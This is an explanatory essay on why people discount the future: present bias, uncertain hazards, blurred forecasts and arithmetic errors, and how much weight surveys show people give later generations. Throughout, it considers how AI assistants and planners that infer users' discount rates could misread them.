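The estimate for money depends on the method. An earlier version of the same analysis put the corrected β at 0.87, with an interval (0.82 to 0.92) that barely overlaps the later one. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments in which people split a budget between an earlier and a later date. People were present-biased on average, but the studies varied widely and somewhat over-reported the bias. The type of reward explained more of the variation than any other factor, though it explained less after a correction for selective reporting.

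Researchers also disagree about what counts as the present. *How Soon is Now?* describes an experiment with 494 people in Kenya that used mobile money to pay some of them straight after the session and others at the close of the business day. Present bias appeared only when the money arrived straight away, with estimates of β from 0.902 to 0.924. An experiment that pays "today" but with a delay of a few hours could therefore miss the bias.

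Present bias may depend as much on certainty as on immediacy. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. Experimenters often carry out only one of a person's many choices, picked at random, so they may underestimate the bias.

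Studies across countries suggest that these patterns are not limited to rich countries. In *The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting*, Ruggeri and colleagues tested 13,629 people in 61 countries for five anomalies in choices over time, including present bias, and found them at consistent rates. They reported that people varied more within countries than between them. Lower-income groups did not differ significantly from others, but high inflation and greater inequality were associated with more extreme or inconsistent choices. Inflation is a good reason to want money sooner, so part of what looks like a national taste may be a response to circumstances.

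### A risk of unknown size

If a promised reward can disappear at any time, and the risk of this (the hazard rate, λ) is the same every day, the chance that the reward survives for a time t is exp(−λt). Someone who knows λ and has no other reason for impatience therefore discounts exponentially.

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out what happens when the person does not know λ. Let their belief about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are more likely than high ones. The density is (1/k)exp(−λ/k). To find the chance that the reward survives, the person averages exp(−λt) over every possible hazard, weighting each by its density:

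∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. It falls more slowly at long delays because a reward that lasts that long probably faces a low hazard. Averaging discount rates across people has a similar effect. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that the usual exponential discounting in reinforcement learning corresponds to certainty about the hazard.

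A person with this belief need not reverse their plans. With k = 1 per day, the function is 1/(1+t), as in the earlier example of $100 and $110. On the first day the person takes the $100, because tomorrow's payment has only an even chance of surviving. But like the hyperbolic discounter, they plan to wait for the $110 when the same choice is a month away.

But if both offers still stand on day 30, the hazard is probably low, because the promises have lasted a month. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the general rule for updating the belief, which here lowers the expected hazard from 1 per day to 1/31 per day. The chance that the reward lasts one more day is now 31/32, so $110 tomorrow is worth about $107, and the person keeps to the plan.

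Halevy (2005) proved this more generally in *Diminishing Impatience*. The observed discount rate is the rate of pure time preference plus the hazard rate. A person who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule keeps to their plans if and only if their rate of pure time preference is constant, however the hazard rate changes. They become more patient about longer delays exactly when the hazard rate falls with time. For instance, a firm that has kept a promise for a year will probably keep it for another week.

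Hyperbolic choice can therefore be reasonable when the risk is steady, its size is unknown and the promise is new. It stops being reasonable if the person ignores what they have learned and returns to their original belief about the risk each day. That person would take the $100 on day 30, as if the promise had been made that day.

The result also suggests that people who state both preferences on the same day may just be cautious about new promises, which is another reason to doubt that they would later reverse those preferences. Experiments like Reddinger's, which repeat the same choice later, are much better evidence of a real reversal.

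Risk is unlikely to explain all observed impatience. The person who was indifferent between $50 today and $75 in 30 days had a k of 1/60. If risk alone explained this, they would have to think that a promise had an even chance of failing within 60 days, and few shops are that unreliable. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note that the risk of death predicts discount rates one or two orders of magnitude below those observed in people and animals. Death also becomes more likely with age, which by itself should make discounting steeper at long delays. Halevy shows that the expected hazard can still fall if people don't know how frail they are and learn from surviving.

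### Patient people with blurred forecasts

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that people with no time preference at all can behave like hyperbolic discounters. Laibson had earlier helped to popularise present bias as an explanation of individual choices, and this model offers a rival one. It works as follows:

1. A future event has a true value u. When the person imagines the event, they get an estimate s, which equals u plus a random error.
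2. The variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, so it is σ_ε²t.
3. From experience, the person knows that events of this kind have an average value μ and a variance σ_u².
4. They combine the estimate with this experience by Bayes' rule, which gives a forecast of μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1+αt) and α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

If μ is 0, the average forecast is u/(1+αt). The person discounts the forecast because it is unreliable, not because the event comes later.

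Preferences can then reverse. Suppose α is 0.1 per day, one reward is worth 4, and another, ten days later, is worth 6. When the rewards are 50 and 60 days away, the average forecasts are 4/6, or 0.67, and 6/7, or 0.86, so most people choose the later reward. When the first is available immediately, they see its value of 4 clearly, but their average forecast of the later one is only 6/2 = 3. They take the first, although the second would have been better for them.

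These people don't want to bind themselves in advance, because they expect to know more later. An assistant that locked them into the early plan would get them the reward worth 6 in this example, but in other cases it would stop them from using what they had learned. The assistant would do better to tell them what the later reward is worth.

Gabaix and Laibson describe a "confused social scientist" who fits an ordinary discounting model to these people's choices. The scientist gets their utilities right, up to scale, but reports D(t) as a time preference that they don't have. Inverse reinforcement learning with a fitted discount function could make the same mistake. An assistant that respected this supposed preference would plan as if it shared their poor foresight, even if its own forecasts were excellent.

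Setting β to 1 wouldn't reliably fix the problem, because blurred forecasts move towards the average for events of that kind, which isn't always zero. If the average is 1, an event truly worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is. For example, someone who usually enjoys parties may look forward for weeks to one they could have predicted would be dull.

Several findings fit the model. In one experiment that Gabaix and Laibson cite, monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting when the task resembled foraging. In another, people who had an hour to think before dividing up some work chose more patiently than those who decided at once. Discount rates are also only weakly correlated between different kinds of decision, which is odd if patience is one general trait. Other evidence is more ambiguous. Alcohol and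 mental distraction make people less patient, but they could weaken self-control as well as foresight.

### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether the arithmetic of discounting itself contributes to hyperbolic choices. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments and "atemporal mirrors" of the same payments. The mirror of $50 in 12 months was $50 shrunk by 4 percent 12 times and paid immediately. This is worth about $31, however patient the person is.

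People made the same kind of error in both tasks, marking payments down too much after a few shrinkings and too little after many. In the real delay task, people's implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra shrinkings, or 86 percent as much. A standard β-δ analysis of the mirrors gave a β of 0.85, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence of present bias, although nobody had to wait. Answers to matching questions in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.34, so the same errors probably affected both.

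In a second experiment, 645 people valued delayed payments, answered some questions twice and said how sure they were of their answers. Where they were certain and consistent, the decline in impatience was only a tenth as strong as in their other answers. Enke and colleagues conclude that mistakes account for at least 90 percent of the decline. That figure is less secure than the mirror result, because people may be surest about choices in which they also have simpler preferences. But the decline also became steeper when the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, such as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", and imposed a 25-second time limit.

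A small present bias remained after these tests. When the researchers postponed both payments by four to six months, implied annual impatience fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, for both hypothetical money and real food-delivery vouchers. Adding the same number of shrinkings to both options in the mirror tasks had the opposite effect. People's uncertainty about their answers didn't predict the fall either, so this bias seems to come from something other than mistakes.

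The mirrors suggest a different problem from the one in Gabaix and Laibson's model, because people knew exactly what $50 was worth and still made mistakes when combining it with a number of steps. An assistant can fix this by doing the calculation for them. This help won't always make them look more patient, because people who were unsure of their answers were too impatient over short delays but too patient over long ones.

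These results are strong evidence against inferring people's tastes from their answers to questions about money. They are weaker evidence about the gym member, who probably isn't doing compound arithmetic when deciding to stay on the sofa. Enke and colleagues think similar errors may affect choices about consumption, but they tested this only with the vouchers.

### Fear of extinction

People can also discount the future because they doubt that anyone will be there to enjoy it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, separate a person's yearly risk of dying, m, from humanity's yearly risk of extinction, M, and leave out every other reason for impatience. A selfish person then multiplies the value of a benefit by (1−m)(1−M) for each year of delay. Someone who cares about their whole family line, in a population of constant size, multiplies it by only 1−M because, unless humanity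 goes extinct, children can enjoy what their parents don't live to see.

These formulas use the risks people believe they face, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Suppose that someone who cares about their family line thinks M is 0.1 percent, then reads frightening news and raises their estimate to 2 percent. The weight they give to a benefit in 50 years falls from 0.95 to 0.36. Growiec and Prettner call it a paradox that greater danger makes people less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing that danger.

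Growiec and Prettner allow an important exception for measures that people expect to reduce the risk. Someone who puts M at 2 percent expects humanity to last about another 50 years. A programme that permanently halved the risk would add about 50 more, so even a frightened person has good reason to pay for it. The paradox applies more clearly to investments that leave the risk unchanged, such as slow forest planting, and to prevention that people don't believe will work. The model is also purely theoretical, and Growiec and Prettner present no data on whether frightened people become less patient.

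If people discount the future because they fear a catastrophe, a system that learns from them during a scare could mistake their fear for a taste for earlier rewards. It might keep neglecting the 2070s long after the scare had passed, or even though its own estimate of the risk had been low throughout. A system that learned from people who dismissed a real danger would make the opposite mistake and give too much weight to benefits that might never arrive. In both cases the designer should separate people's beliefs from their tastes and use the best available estimate of the risk.

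The relevant risk depends on who will benefit. An assistant planning someone's retirement should allow for the chance that they die first. If it is managing a gift to their grandchildren, it should allow for the risk of human extinction instead, since the giver's death doesn't make the gift worth less.

### Counting the risk once

Suppose a person's choices imply a discount rate of 3 percent a year, of which 2 points reflect a perceived risk of losing the benefit and the remaining 1 point is impatience. A system that can estimate the risk itself should keep only the 1 point for impatience and add its own risk estimate. If it estimates the risk at 0.5 percent a year, it should discount at 1.5 percent.

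The table shows the weight that three procedures give to a benefit 30 years away, using exp(−rate × 30).

| Procedure | System estimates the risk at 0.5% | System estimates the risk at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over 1% and add the system's estimate | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Copy the observed 3% and add nothing | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Copy the observed 3% and add the system's estimate | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The last procedure counts the risk twice. A designer could make this mistake without noticing, because a planner that simulates the future may include the risk without an explicit hazard rate. If the benefit fails to arrive in some simulated futures, the average benefit already reflects that risk. Discounting the average at the full 3 percent reduces it for the same risk again.

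The system should subtract the 2 percent that the person believed in when they chose, not its own estimate of 0.5 percent. If it subtracted 0.5 percent, it would record a taste of 2.5 percent and treat the person's exaggerated fear as a preference.

A constant 2 percent may also be too simple. If the person is unsure of the hazard in the way Sozou described, with a mean of 2 percent, the rate they apply at a 30-year delay is 0.02/1.6, or 1.25 percent. Subtracting 2 points at every delay would then understate their remaining impatience about the distant future.

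Even the remaining 1 percent may not be pure taste. Tannira and Bettencourt show that a reward that grows more slowly than an observer assumes produces the same choices as steeper discounting. Food spoils and money can earn interest, so a person may look less patient about food even if their attitude to waiting is the same for both. Part of the 1 percent could also come from people expecting to become richer or forecasting imprecisely.

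### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts a different response when something other than the delay changes.

| Change | If the cause is taste | If it is perceived risk | If it is poor foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted guarantee of the later reward | Little effect | More patience | Little effect |
| Better information about how good the reward will be | Little effect | Little effect | Choices move towards the reward's true value |
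| The same choice again, closer to the date | Reversal if the taste is present-biased | No reversal if the person learns from the reward's survival | Reversal possible |
| An offer of commitment | Attractive to people who foresee a reversal | No reason to accept | No reason to accept |
| The same calculation with no delay | No hyperbolic pattern | No hyperbolic pattern | Hyperbolic pattern if the arithmetic is the problem |

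Commitment is the weakest of these tests, since naive people also decline it and others accept it for reasons unrelated to self-control.

Researchers can test for perceived risk by asking people how likely they think they are to receive a reward. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* divides Sozou's explanation into two claims: that this perceived probability falls hyperbolically with delay, and that people value a reward at its size multiplied by that probability. If people discount more steeply than the second claim allows, risk can't be the whole explanation. Enke and colleagues reduced the risk directly by putting every voucher into the person's account within hours, even if the person couldn't use it for months. Impatience still fell steeply with delay. In that experiment, doubts about payment therefore don't seem to be the main cause of that fall.

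Changing the form of the question can help separate taste from error. Experimenters usually name a delayed sum and ask what amount today would be equally good. They could instead name both amounts and ask what delay would make them equally good. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) predicts that people's answers drift towards the middle of the range when the comparison is difficult, and that this drift reverses the usual hyperbolic pattern when the question asks for a delay. Confusion should therefore exaggerate a genuine hyperbolic taste under the first question and hide some of it under the second, so asking both would give a rough range for the taste.

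The evidence for a real taste for the present is strongest in experiments where people do unpleasant work or consume something. In these experiments β is well below 1, and Reddinger found a stronger bias when the consequence was certain, which is hard to explain by doubt that it would happen. But none of them varied risk, information and delay separately for the same people in a choice like whether to exercise, so it is still unknown how much taste, uncertainty and poor foresight each contribute to impatience in such choices.

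Even if impatience is shown to come from taste, that taste could take more than one form. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, model borrowers whose patience varies randomly between periods. These borrowers are consistent because they plan for the variation and still agree with their plans later. But if they wrongly expect to be patient, they can behave exactly like naive people with present bias. The standard analysis finds that such borrowers repay too late and consume too early. Chatterjee and Garrett judge the borrowers by the patience they actually have at each date, and find that the loan contracts often make them consume too late. A designer who used the wrong model could therefore push these borrowers in the wrong direction.

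An assistant could run simple versions of these tests. It could offer the gym member a refund if illness stops them from going, show them how they rated their last ten workouts, and ask about Tuesday's workout both a week ahead and on the day. If the refund changes their mind, they were probably worried about risk. If the ratings do, they had probably misjudged how much they would enjoy going. If they understand this and still choose to stay at home, they may well have a taste for rest now, and the assistant needs a reason other than better information to override it.

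## Is neglect of descendants the same thing as impatience?

If people neglect their descendants for the same reason they skip the gym, a system that corrects present bias will help later generations without anyone having to decide how much those generations count. If the reasons differ, the system could remove present bias completely and leave the neglect almost unchanged.

Suppose that repairing the town's wells would cost current residents 1 today and be worth 30 to the people who live there in 2200. If current residents give those people's welfare a weight of 0.02, the repair is worth 0.6 to them, or 0.3 if they also have a β of 0.5. Setting β to 1 raises the value from 0.3 to 0.6, which is still less than the cost. The main obstacle is the weight of 0.02, which can't be inferred from how the residents behave at the gym.

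Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting one's own later welfare from discounting the welfare of other people who will be alive later. The distinction is clear in theory, but we need surveys and experiments to find out whether people's attitudes reflect it.

### Lives now and lives later

The best-known evidence that people neglect later generations comes from questions about saving lives. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households. In one version, interviewers said that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now, and that the government could afford to save only one group. They asked respondents to choose, then changed the number of later lives and asked again. Different respondents answered for different delays, and the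 median answers were as follows.

| Delay in years | Later lives judged equal to one life now | Implied annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 44 | 3.8% |

Many people held much stronger views than the median. Forty-seven percent preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 people in 100 years. At the other extreme, about 10 percent chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

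These answers look a lot like impatience. The discount rate falls with delay, as it does for money. Over five years the median discount rate for money was 20 percent, close to the rate for lives, and people who always took the money early also discounted lives more steeply. But Cropper and colleagues compared money with lives only over five and ten years, and most of the people a programme would save in five years are already alive. The comparison is therefore evidence of a link between impatience about money and impatience about helping one's contemporaries, but very little evidence about how people value descendants.

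Among those who chose the present programme at both 25 and 50 years, 31 percent said that technology would provide other ways to save people later and 15 percent said that the future was uncertain, so nearly half gave a belief about the future as their reason. Another 32 percent said that people should live day by day, which is closer to impatience.

For delays of 25 years or more, people with children under 18 at home had discount rates about 1.5 percentage points higher than other people. Cropper and colleagues suggest that these parents wanted to protect their children while the children were still young. If so, a system that inferred indifference to the next generation from their answers would be badly wrong.

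### The same question in other words

A later survey of 401 people varied the question and got very different results. In many versions, respondents showed no preference for current generations. In one, 80% chose to save 100 lives in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations rather than 300 lives in their own.

About 11,000 adults answered a similar question in a national survey in Britain between 2013 and 2015. When one health policy saved equal numbers of lives in all three generations, 54 percent chose it. Only 13 percent chose the policy that did most for their own generation, although a standard cost-benefit analysis with a discount rate of 3.5 percent would have ranked that policy first.

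The researchers worried that people were choosing the equal split only because it looked fair, so they replaced it with an option that saved more lives in each successive generation. Fifty-one percent chose the new option, and fewer than one in four favoured their own generation. When the policies protected buildings from floods instead of saving lives, about three in ten favoured their own generation. Replacing the equal split may have exaggerated people's generosity, because they had to choose between favouring their own generation and strongly favouring later ones.

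The British questions mentioned "your grandchildren's generation", while the American ones mentioned strangers living at a future date. Someone's grandchildren may well be among the people alive in 50 years, but the American wording doesn't bring them to mind. If impatience were the main cause of neglect, mentioning grandchildren should make little difference, because the delay is the same. The contrast suggests that people respond to who will benefit as well as when. But the surveys also differed in the numbers of lives and kinds of choice they offered, so this isn't a clean test.

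### How certain people want to be

In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law et al. (2024) varied the chance of saving someone across six studies with 5,095 Americans in total. In one, 489 people chose between a 50 percent chance of saving one person now and some chance of saving one person in the future. The researchers varied the future chance from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 to find where each person switched. They also reversed the task, fixing the future chance at 50 percent and varying the present one.

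If people compare options by multiplying the chance of success by how much they value the life, each switching point implies a weight for a future life. For example, if a 58.4 percent chance of saving someone in 100 years is as good as a 50 percent chance of saving someone now, the future life has a weight of 50/58.4, or 0.86.

| Years ahead | Future chance equal to a 50% chance now | Implied weight | Present chance equal to a 50% chance in the future | Implied weight |
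|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.4% | 0.86 | 36.5% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 60.1% | 0.83 | 28.5% | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 62.1% | 0.81 | 24.1% | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 65.5% | 0.76 | 21.8% | 0.44 |

The weights fall very slowly. In the first version of the task, the weight drops only from 0.86 to 0.76 as the delay grows from 100 years to 100,000. A constant yearly discount rate that gave 0.86 after 100 years would give almost zero after 100,000. Even a hyperbolic function that gave 0.86 after 100 years would give less than 0.01.

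A single reduction in the weight given to everyone who isn't alive now, followed by almost no further discounting, would fit these answers much better. The β-δ form, which began as a model of altruism between generations, has this shape when δ is very close to 1. But a β fitted to these answers might measure how much less people care about others, and be unrelated to the present bias that keeps someone on the sofa. If so, a designer who corrected both because each gave a β below 1 would be treating limited concern for strangers as a failure of self-control.

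The weights are too unreliable to put into a system's objective. In another study, with 499 people, the future option saved ten lives instead of one. Participants valued a 50 percent chance of saving one person now as much as a 51.8 percent chance of saving ten people in 100 years, which implies a weight of just under 0.1 for each future person. So people wanted almost as much certainty for ten future lives as for one. They may have paid little attention to the number, or their answers may have drifted towards the middle of the scale, as answers tend to when a comparison is difficult. For the same delay of 100 years, the median answer in Cropper and colleagues' surveys implies a weight of 1/44, or about 0.02. Three ways of asking about strangers a century from now give weights of roughly 0.86, 0.1 and 0.02.

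The averages in the table also leave out many people. They include only those with a clear switching point at every date, which was 154 of the 489 participants in the first version and 358 in the second.

People accepted more uncertainty when the uncertain option would save someone alive today. The difference was large with one future life at stake (0.97 standard deviations) and moderate with ten (0.53). Law et al. suggest that people may want a higher chance of success before helping someone whose life they value less. In their later experiments, people's beliefs about certainty also seemed to affect how much they cared about future generations, but not the reverse. Some apparent indifference to future people may therefore be doubt about whether anyone can help them.

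### Social bias or time bias

Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that pure time preference is the wrong explanation for how people treat later generations. People do seem to have such a preference about their own pleasures and pains. But when they give less weight to future people, Greene thinks the most plausible interpretation is that they are biased against people who are socially distant from them. Greene also considers social bias a better moral reason than time bias for discounting future people's welfare, and proposes that economists use measured social discounting in place of pure time preference. (This is not the social discount rate that Parfit opposed, which depends on time.)

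Some evidence suggests that people show time bias only about their own lives. In one experiment, participants thought that future work deserved more compensation than past work when the work was their own, but not when it was someone else's. Other experiments have given mixed results.

Psychologists measure social discounting by asking how much money a person would give up so that someone else receives a fixed sum. In *Social discounting and delay discounting*, Rachlin and Jones (2008) usually set the sum at $75 and found that this amount fell hyperbolically with social distance. The formula is the same as for delay, except that the other person's rank in closeness replaces time. With a discount rate of k = 0.05, for instance, someone would give up $50 so that the tenth-closest person in their life receives $75, and $12.50 for the hundredth.

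Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026) compare the two explanations most directly in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*. They measured both kinds of discounting in 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries. Students who discounted less by social distance cared more about future generations, and so did students who discounted less by delay. Social discounting was the stronger predictor, as Greene would expect. But if social bias were the whole explanation, it is hard to see why delay discounting would predict anything. These are correlations between answers to similar questions, so they could partly reflect a general tendency to give generous or patient-sounding answers.

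Research on concern for future generations also suggests that the two attitudes overlap but are not the same. Across eight studies with 6,866 participants, about 20 percent reported high concern for future generations that did not decline with distance in time. These people also tended to be more concerned about their own futures. However, no related attitude, including those about one's own future, shared more than half of its variance with concern for future generations.

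One of those studies randomly assigned roughly 900 participants to answer first about people living 100, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 years from now. Their first answers did not differ detectably between the four dates. People may therefore discount later generations mainly when a question makes them compare one generation with another. But many of the answers were close to the top of the scale, which could have hidden a real decline.

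Greene's view explains preferences over short delays less well. People saved in five years are hardly more socially distant than people saved today, but the median person in Cropper and colleagues' survey wanted a programme to save 2.3 people in five years for each person saved now. Social bias can't explain that, but impatience, doubts about the programme or faith in technology might.

A purely social account also has trouble explaining the effect of long delays. In Law et al.'s tasks every beneficiary was a stranger, but people still gave less weight to strangers who would live later. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* found that people place future generations below even marginalised groups alive today, and below nonhuman groups. This suggests that something beyond the ordinary distance between strangers lowers the standing of future people. Greene could reply that people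 imagine those who will live in 100,000 years as especially foreign, but then time would still matter, because it would make people seem more distant. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* describes empathy as biased towards the present, which is one way this could happen.

A better test would vary the date and the relationship separately. Researchers could ask people how much they value a benefit to their own grandchild in 10 years or in 40, and the same benefits to a stranger's grandchild. If concern fell at the same rate with delay for both children, impatience or uncertainty would be the likelier cause. If it depended mostly on whose grandchild would benefit, the cause would be social bias.

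Overall, the evidence favours a modest version of Greene's claim. Social distance seems to matter more than impatience when people judge later generations, but doubt about the future and distance in time probably matter too. So a designer can't assume that correcting someone's present bias will also correct their neglect of descendants.

### What a system could learn from

An assistant's data mostly cover what its user eats, buys, saves and clicks on, and little of this visibly affects anyone a century from now. Saving seems more relevant, but a couple who put away a fifth of their income may be expecting a long retirement. Even if the system inferred their β and δ perfectly from these records, those parameters would not show how much they care about people in 2200. A reward function with no term for those people would give them zero weight without any evidence that the couple does.

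Other kinds of behaviour are more informative but hard to interpret. A person may leave a large bequest out of concern for their heirs, or because they kept the money in case they lived to 100. Someone who leaves nothing may care about their children but expect them to be much richer. Bequests also usually go to a few chosen heirs, so they reveal little about a person's concern for strangers in the next century.

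Votes depend heavily on whether people think a policy will work. Suppose a water policy costs current residents 3 and would bring later residents 30. A resident supports it if w × p × 30 is more than 3, where w is the weight they give to later residents and p is how likely they think the policy is to succeed. Someone with a w of 0.3 who gives the policy a 25 percent chance will vote against it. So will someone who is sure it will succeed but has a w of 0.05. A system given only their votes could not infer which of them cared six times as much about later residents.

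This problem arises in surveys about policy. In *Governing for Future Generations*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2021) asked 4,723 people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China about policies to reduce global warming or public debt, which the survey presented as costly for people today and beneficial for people in the future. Support depended more on trust in parliament than on concern for future generations.

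The survey also included an experiment on trust in governments. Some people heard that their government had reduced warming or debt, and others heard only that it had said it was introducing policies to do so. In every country except China, those who heard only the announcement expected fewer benefits. When Fairbrother and colleagues instead asked whether people would accept a lower standard of living so that future people could live better, concern predicted the answers more strongly than trust did. A direct question about sacrifice may therefore be a better guide to concern than a vote, although people can promise a sacrifice in a survey without having to make it.

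In these surveys, people who expected living standards to rise were more willing to sacrifice, the opposite of what economic theory would suggest. This is perhaps because people who trust their institutions are also more optimistic about the future. A designer who assumed that people neglect the future because they expect their descendants to be rich would have made the wrong correction for these respondents.

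Neglect of descendants can also depend on what people expect from one another. A resident who cares about later residents may still see no point in using less water if she expects her neighbours to keep pumping, because one household can't save an aquifer alone. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos asked 499 people about their own concern and another 499 to guess the average American's answers. Answers could range up to 50 generations of 25 years each.

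| Question | Average of people's own answers | Average guess about others |
|---|---|---|
| Generations before moral concern falls to zero | 28 | 21 |
| Generations to consider in collective decisions | 17 | 13 |
| Generations for the government to consider | 16 | 13 |

The gaps are small to moderate, at 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations. But if the town's residents underestimate their neighbours in the same way, some will keep pumping because they wrongly expect everyone else to. A system that learned from their water use would underestimate their concern. The surveys did not test whether telling people the true averages changes what they do.

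The number of generations people give again depends on how researchers ask. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked a different sample of Americans a similar question about collective decisions. The average answer was about 11 generations, compared with 17 in the table. Their question began by telling respondents that most people share an obligation to protect the world for future generations, which seems unlikely to have lowered the answers.

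A short exercise about how people are connected across time also increased the number of generations that participants cared about. If a person's own reflection should decide, a system might give this expanded concern more weight than their first answer. But it would need to determine whether the exercise had informed people or just encouraged them to give a more generous answer.

Donations cost money, so they are harder to dismiss than stated concern. Law and colleagues cite earlier findings that people who care equally about all future generations give more to charities that work for the future. A donation to such a charity is therefore some evidence of concern, but not donating is much weaker evidence of a lack of concern, since the person may never have heard of the charity or may doubt that it achieves anything.

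A system could reduce these ambiguities by asking about beliefs as well as preferences. For a scheme to save water, it could ask each resident how likely the scheme is to work, how rich they expect later residents to be and how many neighbours they think will join. It could then offer a pledge that takes effect only if 60 percent of households sign. If a resident refuses to sign even though they believe the scheme would work, later residents will need the water and they would give up little themselves, they probably care very little about the people who will live there.

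## How much weight each choice gives to future generations

Suppose an AI system has to choose between one unit of welfare for people alive today and N units for people alive in 100 years. Under any discount function, the two options are equally good when N equals 1 divided by the function's weight at 100 years. The larger this break-even N is, the less the future group counts.

The rates in the table are illustrative and describe how someone might treat their own future. Whether such rates should apply to other people's welfare is disputed. A designer could apply them that way without noticing, by fitting one discount function to a user's everyday choices and then using it for every consequence the system predicts.

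| Discount function | Break-even N, 100 years | Break-even N, 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 a year | 11 | 51 |
| Exponential matching the hyperbola's first year (γ = 1/1.1) | 13,800 | 500 billion billion |
| Exponential matching the hyperbola's rate in year 100 (about 0.9% a year) | 2.5 | 92 |
| β = 0.7, δ = 0.97 | 30 | 5.9 million |
| β = 1, δ = 0.97 | 21 | 4.1 million |
| No pure time preference | 1 | 1 |

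The first three rows could all come from the same person. Someone with a k of 0.1 takes about 9 percent off a benefit for the first year of delay, but only about 0.9 percent for the hundredth. An exponential function has a single rate, so a designer who wants a consistent agent has to choose which of these two rates to keep. Either rate makes the agent consistent, but keeping the first year's rate makes descendants count less than a thousandth as much as they did under the hyperbola, while keeping the rate from year 100 makes them count more than four times as much.

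The first-year match is the formula γ = 1/(1+k), which Moore and colleagues proposed for reminder apps. A designer who reused it in a system that plans reservoirs would give almost no weight to outcomes a century away. The mean hazard rate, γ = e^(−k), is even more extreme, with an N of about 22,000. The problem gets worse with a steeper hyperbola. When k is 1/60 a day, as in the shop refund example, the hyperbola gives an N of about 600, while the exponential that matches its first day gives an N with more than 260 digits.

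The exponential based on year 100 gives descendants more weight than the hyperbola does for about the first 410 years. After that it gives them less, because any constant rate above zero eventually discounts more heavily than a rate that keeps falling toward zero.

Removing present bias changes N much less than a small increase in δ does. Raising β from 0.7 to 1 lowers N from 30 to 21, the same effect as bringing the benefit about 12 years closer. Raising δ from 0.97 to 0.98, with β still at 0.7, lowers N from 30 to 11. Over 500 years, the same change in δ lowers N from 5.9 million to about 35,000, while raising β to 1 still lowers it by only 30 percent. What descendants receive therefore depends almost entirely on δ, and a designer who corrects present bias still has to choose δ between generations.

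Experts also disagree about the rate of pure time preference. Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes a survey by Drupp and colleagues in which the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent. These rates give an N of 1, 1.6 and 3 after 100 years, and of 1, 12 and about 240 after 500. Governments disagree too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the official US estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon emissions was $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden, and attributes much of this volatility to discount rates.

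### Averaging people who disagree

A system that serves a whole town will have users with different discount rates. Suppose Ann discounts later people's welfare at 1 percent a year and Carl at 5 percent. The system could average their rates, which gives 3 percent and an N of about 20 after 100 years. Or it could average the weights they give to each date, where a rate r gives a weight of e^(−rt) after t years.

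| Years ahead | Ann's weight | Carl's weight | Average weight | Constant rate that gives this average | Break-even N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.971 | 2.98% | 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 2.13% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.67% | 5.3 |
| 500 | 0.007 | almost 0 | 0.003 | 1.14% | 297 |

The combined rate starts close to 3 percent and falls towards Ann's 1 percent. By year 100, Carl's weight is so small that Ann's makes up 98 percent of the total. The economist Martin Weitzman proved the general result in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). If a planner doesn't know what interest rate will prevail in the distant future, averaging the possible discount factors produces a rate that falls to the lowest one. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman applied the idea to the opinions of 2,160 economists. Even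 if each of them believes in a constant rate, their disagreement makes the combined rate decline significantly.

Whether averaging weights counts Ann and Carl equally depends on how the weights are scaled. The table gives each of them a weight of 1 for today. If the system instead scaled their weights so that each person's added up to the same total over all time, Carl would have five times as much say as Ann about today, and N after 100 years would be about 15. Ann would still come to dominate the distant future, but it would take longer.

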